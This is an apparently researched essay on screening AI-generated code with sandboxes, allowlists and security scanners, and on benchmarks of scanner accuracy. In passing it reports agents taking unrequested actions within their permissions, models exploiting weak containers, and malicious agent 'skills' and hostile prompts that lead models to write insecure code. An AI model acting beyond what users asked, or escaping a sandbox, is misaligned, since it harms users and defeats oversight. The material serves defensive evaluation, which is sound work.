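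Defenders of early checks usually accept the need for sandboxes too. Shinde and colleagues recommend several layers, and object to relying on a sandbox alone because starting a new container for every request takes time and controlling its network access is complicated. A check that adds a fraction of a millisecond can reject many bad programs before a container starts. Its error message can also identify the exact import or call the model needs to change, while a failure inside a sandbox may produce only a connection or permission error.

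Startup time is becoming a weaker reason to avoid sandboxes. Pydantic offers *Monty*, a restricted Python interpreter written in Rust, as a sandbox in its own right. It reports that Monty takes 1.2 milliseconds to start and run an agent's code, against about 900 for a local Docker container and 1,900 for a hosted service. smolagents executes the model's code with real Python objects, some of which lead back to the rest of the system. Monty doesn't use the standard Python interpreter, and a program can reach files or the network only through functions and folders that the developer using it has connected. It supports only part of Python, and Pydantic still labels it experimental. *Running Pydantic's Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly* (Willison, 2026) describes running it inside a second sandbox, which would contain the damage if the first one failed.

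A stronger argument for checks is that a sandbox can't prevent harm done through access it has to allow. DSPy, a framework for building software around language models, runs code in a sandbox that by default has no access to the host's files, network or environment variables. The developer then lists the paths and web domains that a task needs. This is also an allowlist, but it covers resources instead of names in the code, and it holds however the program is written. But once the log script has permission to write to `logs`, the sandbox can't protect the other files there.

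Credentials raise the same issue. Hugging Face's sample Docker configuration limits memory and processes and removes special privileges, but it also passes the user's access token into the container because the agent there has to call a model. A program in the container can use that token for anything the token permits. An interpreter that refuses the imports needed to read the token before the program runs gives some protection that the container does not.

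An allowlist of imports and calls can establish that a program may delete files, but not that the user wanted a particular file deleted. Rashidi identifies this difference between permitted and intended actions as a weakness in much of the research, and cites an experiment on agents that do more than the user asked. When researchers removed the sentence stating what the agent was authorised to do, the rate of unrequested actions by Claude Code rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. Each of those actions was within the agent's permissions, so neither a sandbox nor a list of permitted calls would have stopped it. A narrow function like `delete_old_log` could stop such actions, because its author has written part of the intention into the code.

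Sandboxes fail too. Rashidi describes a flaw in runc, software that many containers depend on, that could let a program reach the host's files. Rashidi also describes a benchmark in which capable models found and exploited known weaknesses in badly configured containers. But the survey found no study that settles how much each layer contributes. Its five papers on isolation and six on access control each tested their own defences against attacks they had chosen, and none tested both approaches on the same benchmark.

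## Security scanners measured against tests and exploits

A security scanner is a kind of blocklist that rejects code matching a known bad pattern and accepts everything else. A developer can use one to check almost any program without first deciding which functions the program needs.

Scanners look mainly for code that an attacker could exploit, rather than code that does harm when it runs. For example, a web application that pastes a visitor's text into a database query does no damage until someone sends text that changes the query. The log script does its damage on the first run, without any attacker. It would pass Bandit's standard checks because none of them look for file deletion.

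### How a rule matches code

Bandit, a scanner for Python, builds a syntax tree from the code and runs small checks on it. OpenStack's *bandit.plugins package*, an older guide to these checks, describes one that looks for web applications running in debug mode, as in `app.run(debug=True)`. In Flask, a web library, this setting opens a debugger that lets visitors run any code on the server. Bandit rates each finding for severity and confidence, and this one rates high on both.

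Another check reports all `assert` statements, because Python skips them in optimised mode. It would flag `assert name.endswith(".log")` in the log script, and a model that responded by deleting the line would remove a safeguard, as LlmFix does.

Semgrep covers many languages. A developer could use it to require every `os.remove` in a log-cleaning script to sit inside a test for `.log`:

```yaml
rules:
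  - id: remove-without-log-test
    languages: [python]
    severity: ERROR
    message: Test for the .log extension before deleting
    patterns:
      - pattern: os.remove(...)
      - pattern-not-inside: |
          if <... $NAME.endswith(".log") ...>:
              ...
```

Three dots stand for any arguments or statements, and `$NAME` stands for any expression. The angle brackets let the test appear anywhere in the condition. The rule flags the original log script and accepts the corrected one.

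It also accepts a script that deletes everything except the logs, because the condition `if not name.endswith(".log")` still contains the required test. It flags a correct script that skips non-log files with `continue` and then calls `os.remove` outside any `if`.

Matching the structure of code avoids some simpler mistakes. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, a 2024 comparison, shows three kinds of rule for `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking whether it fits. The first is a regular expression, which matches a sequence of characters. It misses the call if the programmer puts a space before the bracket, and it matches a call that appears only in a comment. The other two, written for Semgrep and Weggli, a similar tool for C, avoid both mistakes because these tools parse the code.

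### Scanning just before the run

Invariant Labs' *Code Validation* documents how an agent-monitoring tool can scan code before it runs. When a model submits code to run, the monitor passes it to the scanner Semgrep and blocks the request if Semgrep reports anything. The sample rule ignores the severity of findings, so a minor finding blocks the run just as a serious one does. Developers can also write rules that check the parsed code, for instance to refuse any program that calls `eval`.

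One example in the documentation reads a line of input and runs it as an operating system command. This code is vulnerable, but dangerous only if someone untrustworthy can type the command. Another downloads a script from the web and runs it immediately, which could do harm on the first run. Semgrep can detect that a download goes straight to the shell, but not what the script will do.

Meta released CodeShield, the scanner that Shinde and colleagues compared with STELP, with the Llama 3 models in 2024. Meta later added it to a larger set of safeguards, which the company uses in production, according to *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025). According to Meta's documentation, *CodeShield*, the scanner works in two stages. The first runs pattern checks in under 100 milliseconds and settles about 90% of inputs. The rest go to a more thorough analysis that averages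 about 300 milliseconds.

CodeShield's two stages keep the typical delay under 70 milliseconds, but the thorough analysis runs only on code that the fast patterns have flagged. It can clear a false alarm, but it can't find a weakness that the first stage missed.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta's report on the security risks of Llama 3, reports a precision of 96% and a recall of 79% for the engine behind CodeShield. Meta's researchers measured these by hand-labelling 50 model replies per programming language to prompts likely to produce insecure code. The engine flagged between 30% and 39% of the largest Llama 3 model's replies to such prompts as insecure.

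CodeShield's precision would probably be lower in ordinary use. If a third of the labelled replies were insecure, the published figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 1.6%. At that rate and with the same recall, about half of the flags would be false alarms in a product where only 2% of programs are insecure. The report warns that CodeShield is "not a panacea" and recommends further testing.

### Three benchmarks with separate judges

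To measure a scanner, researchers need another way to tell which programs are insecure. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues ran Bandit and Semgrep on Python programs written by three open models: DeepSeek-V4.1-flash and two older Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 72 billion parameters. The study used three benchmarks, each with its own test for vulnerable code.

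SecEvalPlus has 140 small tasks, with one set of tests for whether a program works and another for whether it is secure. BaxBench tasks involve writing web servers, and the researchers used the 84 tasks that need only a single Python file. The benchmark starts each server in a container and attacks it with real exploits.

RiskyPy's 73 tasks favour the scanners, because its developers kept a task only if Bandit or Semgrep flagged a strong model's solution. GPT-5.1 judged whether each program was secure, and its verdicts are less certain than a successful exploit. When two experienced engineers labelled 50 of the programs, they agreed with each other on only 66% of them, and GPT-5.1 agreed with one engineer on 74% and the other on 72%.

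The table covers only programs that worked. A program counts as flagged if either scanner reported anything above a minimum severity.

| Benchmark and model | Working programs | Insecure | Flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus, Qwen 14B | 102 | 87.3% | 5.9% | 83.3% | 5.6% |
| SecEvalPlus, Qwen 72B | 280 | 81.1% | 5.4% | 80.0% | 5.3% |
| SecEvalPlus, DeepSeek | 347 | 62.0% | 3.5% | 75.0% | 4.2% |
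| BaxBench, Qwen 14B | 12 | 66.7% | 83.3% | 70.0% | 87.5% |
| BaxBench, Qwen 72B | 67 | 61.2% | 37.3% | 68.0% | 41.5% |
| BaxBench, DeepSeek | 166 | 41.0% | 34.3% | 38.6% | 32.4% |
| RiskyPy, Qwen 14B | 53 | 56.6% | 75.5% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| RiskyPy, Qwen 72B | 181 | 58.0% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 81.0% |
| RiskyPy, DeepSeek | 211 | 45.5% | 89.6% | 47.6% | 93.8% |

On SecEvalPlus, most working programs were insecure, but the scanners flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of the insecure ones. Their precision was high, at 75% to 83%, only because most of the programs were insecure. For both Qwen models, a flagged program was no more likely to be insecure than any other working program.

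Many of the weaknesses in SecEvalPlus have no pattern for a rule to match. This invented function, which returns an invoice to a user, shows the problem:

```python
def get_invoice(user, number):
    return INVOICES[number]
```

The function never checks that the invoice belongs to the user, so anyone can read anyone else's invoices. The fault is a missing line, and whether that line is needed depends on the application's purpose. A security test can find the fault by requesting another user's invoice and checking whether the function refuses.

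On RiskyPy, the scanners' recall was between 80.0% and 93.8%, but they flagged secure programs almost as often as insecure ones. DeepSeek's 211 working programs included 96 insecure ones. Blocking every flagged program would have stopped 90 of the insecure programs and 99 of the 115 secure ones. The insecure share would have fallen from 45.5% to 27% (6 of the remaining 22).

### A gate that does not reduce the risk

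Scanner flags carried no information about which of DeepSeek's working applications on BaxBench were exploitable. Of the 166 working applications, 68 were exploitable and 98 were not. The scanners flagged 22 of the exploitable applications, a recall of 32.4%, and 35 of the others, a false-alarm rate of 35.7%. A flag is informative only when recall is higher than the false-alarm rate, and here it was slightly lower.

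Suppose a gate blocked all the flagged applications. The share of exploitable applications among the rest would be

(0.410 − 0.343 × 0.386) / (1 − 0.343) ≈ 0.42

or about 42%, compared with 41.0% before. In numbers, 109 applications would remain, of which 46 would be exploitable. The gate would have blocked more than a third of the secure applications without making the rest any safer. The slight rise could easily be chance, especially since the 166 applications come from three runs of the same tasks.

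Much of the problem comes from one Semgrep rule, which flags web servers that listen on the address 0.0.0.0 and so accept connections from other machines. This setting can expose a server that a developer meant to keep private, but the BaxBench tasks require it because the tests and exploits reach the server from outside its container.

The same rule may make recall look better than it is. The researchers counted an exploitable application as caught if it had any warning, so a server with an unsafe database query could count as caught because of a warning about its address. Switching the rule off for this product would remove many false alarms, but it might also remove some of these accidental catches.

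### Vulnerabilities in code without warnings

Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python samples from three security datasets, and 654 produced no findings. They then used a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, to search those 654 for weaknesses, and it identified 394 candidates in 235 files. The same model wrote exploits for the candidates and ran them in isolated containers. The runs confirmed or partly confirmed an exploitable weakness in 95 files, or 14.5% of the 654.

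The true share could be higher, since the researchers tried exploits only where the model had flagged a possible weakness. It could also be lower, because the same model judged whether its exploits had worked. The samples came from datasets with a lot of dangerous code, so the 14.5% doesn't apply to code from an ordinary assistant. One of the datasets also contains programs that carry out risky operations themselves, so the experiment mixes vulnerable code with code that may do harm when run.

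Scanners missed a larger share in an older comparison with human readers. According to *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of a set of programs from GitHub Copilot, while human readers found it in 73.84%. CodeQL therefore caught at most a quarter of what the readers found.

A scanner can also report about the right number of insecure programs while flagging the wrong ones. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), Firouzi and Ghafari compared Semgrep and CodeQL with human labels of programs as vulnerable or secure. Semgrep's overall rate of vulnerable programs was close to the rate in the labels, but only 65% of its reports matched them, and 61% of CodeQL's did. Missed weaknesses and false alarms had partly cancelled out. This is a problem for any study that measures the security of a model's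 code with a scanner alone, and a bigger one for a gate, which has to accept or reject each program.

The weakness also appears outside Python and model-written code. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026), a study of C and C++ code over a decade, reports that Semgrep flagged 46.5% of vulnerable cases and 47.9% of fixed ones. Almost two-thirds of the findings came from one rule against `memset`, a common function for filling memory, which fired equally on vulnerable and fixed code. The test is hard because a repair may change only a single condition, but a scanner that reports the same call before and after the repair can't show whether the repair worked.

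### Warnings as instructions to the model

Even a weak warning could be useful if a model can recognise when it applies. Lunghi and colleagues tested this with a method called Steering, in which software runs Semgrep each time the model finishes a line and the code so far parses. If Semgrep raises a warning, the software deletes the flagged line and everything after it. It then adds the warning and a recommended fix to the user's request, and the model continues from the last remaining line. The request also includes an instruction to ignore any recommendation that conflicts with the task.

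If the same warning comes back, the model rewrites the program from the beginning so it can change an earlier decision, such as which library to import. The software allows at most five such interruptions per program.

The researchers compared Steering with several other methods. Comment works much like Steering but puts the warning into the code as a comment. Once the program is complete, FDSP has the model propose and apply fixes until Bandit reports no issues. With Self-Refine, the model criticises and rewrites its own program without a scanner. The table gives DeepSeek's results on RiskyPy.

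| Method | Works | Secure | Works and secure | Output tokens, relative to no guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 96.3% | 54.3% | 52.5% | 1.0 |
| Comment | 81.3% | 60.3% | 45.7% | 1.9 |
| Steering | 82.2% | 77.6% | 64.4% | 1.7 |
| FDSP | 77.6% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 9.8 |
| Self-Refine | 89.5% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 18.3 |

Steering broke some programs but made more of them secure, so the share that both worked and were secure rose by 11.9 percentage points. Self-Refine did nearly as well, which suggests that much of the gain doesn't require a scanner, but it needed more than ten times as many tokens as Steering. Steering was slow because the software had to run Semgrep after every line and keep restarting the model. It took about 19 seconds per program, compared with 2 seconds without guidance and 16 for FDSP.

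Steering did not help the Qwen models. On RiskyPy, it lowered the share of working, secure programs from 34.7% to 30.6% for the 72-billion-parameter model and from 31.5% to 28.8% for the smaller one. Neither drop is statistically significant, but the results for individual rules suggest why it didn't help. The table combines all three benchmarks and counts the programs in which a rule interrupted the model. "Solved" means an insecure program became secure and still worked, and "broke" means a working program stopped working.

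| What the rule flags | DeepSeek: solved, broke | Qwen 72B: solved, broke |
|---|---|---|
| Running text as code with `eval` | 21, 0 of 33 | 2, 23 of 63 |
| Python's standard XML parser | 30, 2 of 99 | 9, 6 of 99 |
| Rebuilding objects from stored data with `pickle` | 7, 2 of 12 | 3, 6 of 14 |
| Running a command through the shell | 4, 5 of 45 | 1, 3 of 48 |
| A web server open to other machines | 0, 18 of 78 | 0, 13 of 82 |

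To satisfy the XML rule, a model only has to replace the standard parser with a safer one from the `defusedxml` package. Removing `eval` can take much more work. For example, a calculator that passes the user's formula to `eval` needs new code to parse and evaluate the formula. DeepSeek usually managed this kind of change, but the larger Qwen model broke the program in 23 of 63 cases and solved the problem in only two.

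The evidence covers few rules, because only 11 of Semgrep's 225 ever interrupted a model, and only six of those did so ten or more times for any one model. DeepSeek's better results may not be due to greater ability alone, because it is also newer than the Qwen models and comes from a different company.

### When models follow a wrong warning

On BaxBench, Steering reduced the share of DeepSeek's applications that worked and resisted the exploits from 38.9% to 28.6%. The models had followed the warning about 0.0.0.0, typically by switching to an address that accepts connections only from the same machine, so the tests could no longer reach the server.

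Lunghi and colleagues call this overcompliance. In 79 of the 83 cases where the rule fired and the unguided application had worked, the model removed the required setting, although the prompt told it to put the task first. FDSP did more damage, leaving only 2.4% of DeepSeek's applications working.

With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that were successfully exploited fell from 32.1% to 22.2%. Much of this apparent improvement came from applications that had stopped working. Their servers accepted no outside connections, so exploits couldn't reach them. A developer who tested such a server on the machine where it runs might not notice the problem until after deployment.

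Human programmers tend to ignore a tool's warnings when too many are false alarms. They may miss a real weakness, but they leave working code alone, whereas a model that follows every warning can break working code by trying to fix a problem that doesn't exist.

Models did sometimes keep flagged code that the task required. Another rule flags programs that fetch a web address chosen while the program runs, which many RiskyPy tasks ask for. DeepSeek kept the flagged code in 53.4% of those cases. Since models can't do this reliably, Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out warnings that conflict with the task before the model receives them. For example, a developer whose product builds web servers for containers could switch off the rule about 0.0.0.0. They also suggest requiring the model either to fix each finding or to explain, from the specification, why the flagged behaviour is necessary,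 but they have not tested that idea.

### Fewer warnings without more security

A scanner-guided method looks much better than it is if the same scanner also grades the result. On RiskyPy, Lunghi and colleagues compared four scanner-guided methods with no guidance on each of the three models. Guidance significantly increased the share of working programs without scanner warnings in all 12 comparisons. When GPT-5.1's verdicts were used instead of scanner warnings, the share of working, secure programs rose significantly in only two comparisons, both with DeepSeek.

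The two measures sometimes moved in opposite directions. With Comment, the share of DeepSeek's programs that worked and had no warnings rose by 12.3 percentage points, but the share that worked and were secure fell by 6.8 points. With Steering, the first share rose by 25.1 points for the larger Qwen model, while the second fell by 4.1. Neither fall was statistically significant.

A warning can disappear without the program becoming more secure. The warning may have been a false alarm, as it was for 39% to 52% of the flagged working programs on RiskyPy. The model may also change the flagged line but leave another weakness in place. When Steering interrupted DeepSeek over `eval`, 6 of the 33 programs worked and did not trigger that warning but were still insecure.

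Broken code can also pass a scanner. PromSec is a method that rewrites prompts and code to reduce warnings. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) reports that CodeQL rated 98.5% of PromSec's programs secure, but only 15.5% counted as both secure and working. Across the methods in the study, 37% to 60% of the output did not work, and the scanners disproportionately classed this code as secure. A program that does nothing has no vulnerabilities, so a security score means little unless the same programs also pass functional tests.

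### Better results with memory errors in C

Scanner reports were more useful to models in *Helping LLMs improve code generation using feedback from testing and static analysis* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2026). Four older open models, including two versions of Llama 3, each wrote C programs for 100 simple tasks. None of the replies compiled as written, because the prompt asked for an explanation after the code. After a script removed the extra text and added missing libraries, 382 of the 400 programs compiled.

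The researchers then used Infer, a static analyser from Meta, to look for memory errors and similar flaws in 356 of those programs. It reported 44 flaws in 28 programs, and a manual check found only five false alarms. The most common flaw was using a pointer that might be null, which usually crashes the program. Some of these flaws could help an attacker, but many also make programs fail when run.

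The models were poor at finding the flaws themselves. Llama 3 70B recognised only 5 of 25. Gemma 7B recognised 23, but only because it answered "yes" to almost every question about whether a program had a flaw. When the researchers told the models each flaw's type and line and allowed up to six attempts, the models removed 131 of the 170 flaws that Infer could still check (77%). Llama 3 70B and Mixtral did best, removing 39 of 44 each (89%).

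The experiment also used Infer to check whether repairs had succeeded, so it has the same weakness as the scanner-based scores on RiskyPy. A repair could remove Infer's warning and still stop the program from solving its task. Infer still reported 39 flaws at the end, but the researchers judged all but one of these reports to be false alarms. Four models each tried to repair the same code, so the five original false alarms could account for at most 20 of them. The rest were probably flaws that the models had fixed in a way Infer didn't detect.

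The reports the models received plausibly explain the difference from the Python results. About 89% of Infer's original reports were right, and adding a missing pointer check often takes only a line or two. On RiskyPy, around half of the warnings on working programs were false alarms, and several rules required larger changes. Dolcetti and colleagues show that a model can act on an accurate report even when it couldn't have found the flaw alone, but not that the whole program became secure.

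### Hostile input and harmful programs

Insecure code is harder for scanners to catch when someone is trying to make the model write it. *Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) tested three checks on such code from ten small open models. Bandit flagged 21.4% of the vulnerable programs, a check that follows untrusted data through the syntax tree flagged 32.1%, and a language model acting as a judge flagged 71.0%. Together, the three caught 78.4%.

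Munir and colleagues used automatic detectors, rather than people, to identify the vulnerable programs, and those detectors included the screens being tested. When they left out the screen under test, the combined figure fell to 74.5%. Neither figure counts weaknesses that every detector missed, so the true share could be lower still.

All of that code was vulnerable, but it wouldn't necessarily do damage when run. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested static checks on malicious code in *SkillsMetric*. They collected 2,000 ordinary "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that users can add to an agent, and made 266 malicious ones. Their scanner combines five static methods, including searches for dangerous patterns, unusual imports and suspicious movements of data. It caught 62% of the malicious packages.

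The scanner caught 26 of 28 packages that stole data, but none of the 11 that destroyed files or otherwise damaged the user's machine. Eleven is a small sample, but the reason for the failure is clear. Code that steals data often reads a password and sends it over the network, a combination that is rare in ordinary scripts, whereas code that destroys a folder may use the same standard function as a script that cleans up temporary files.

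Chen and colleagues also scanned the instruction files of 138,133 published skills and flagged 1.75% of them. They read the highest-scoring files and found that most belonged to legitimate security tools, such as antivirus scanners, which need dangerous-looking code to work.
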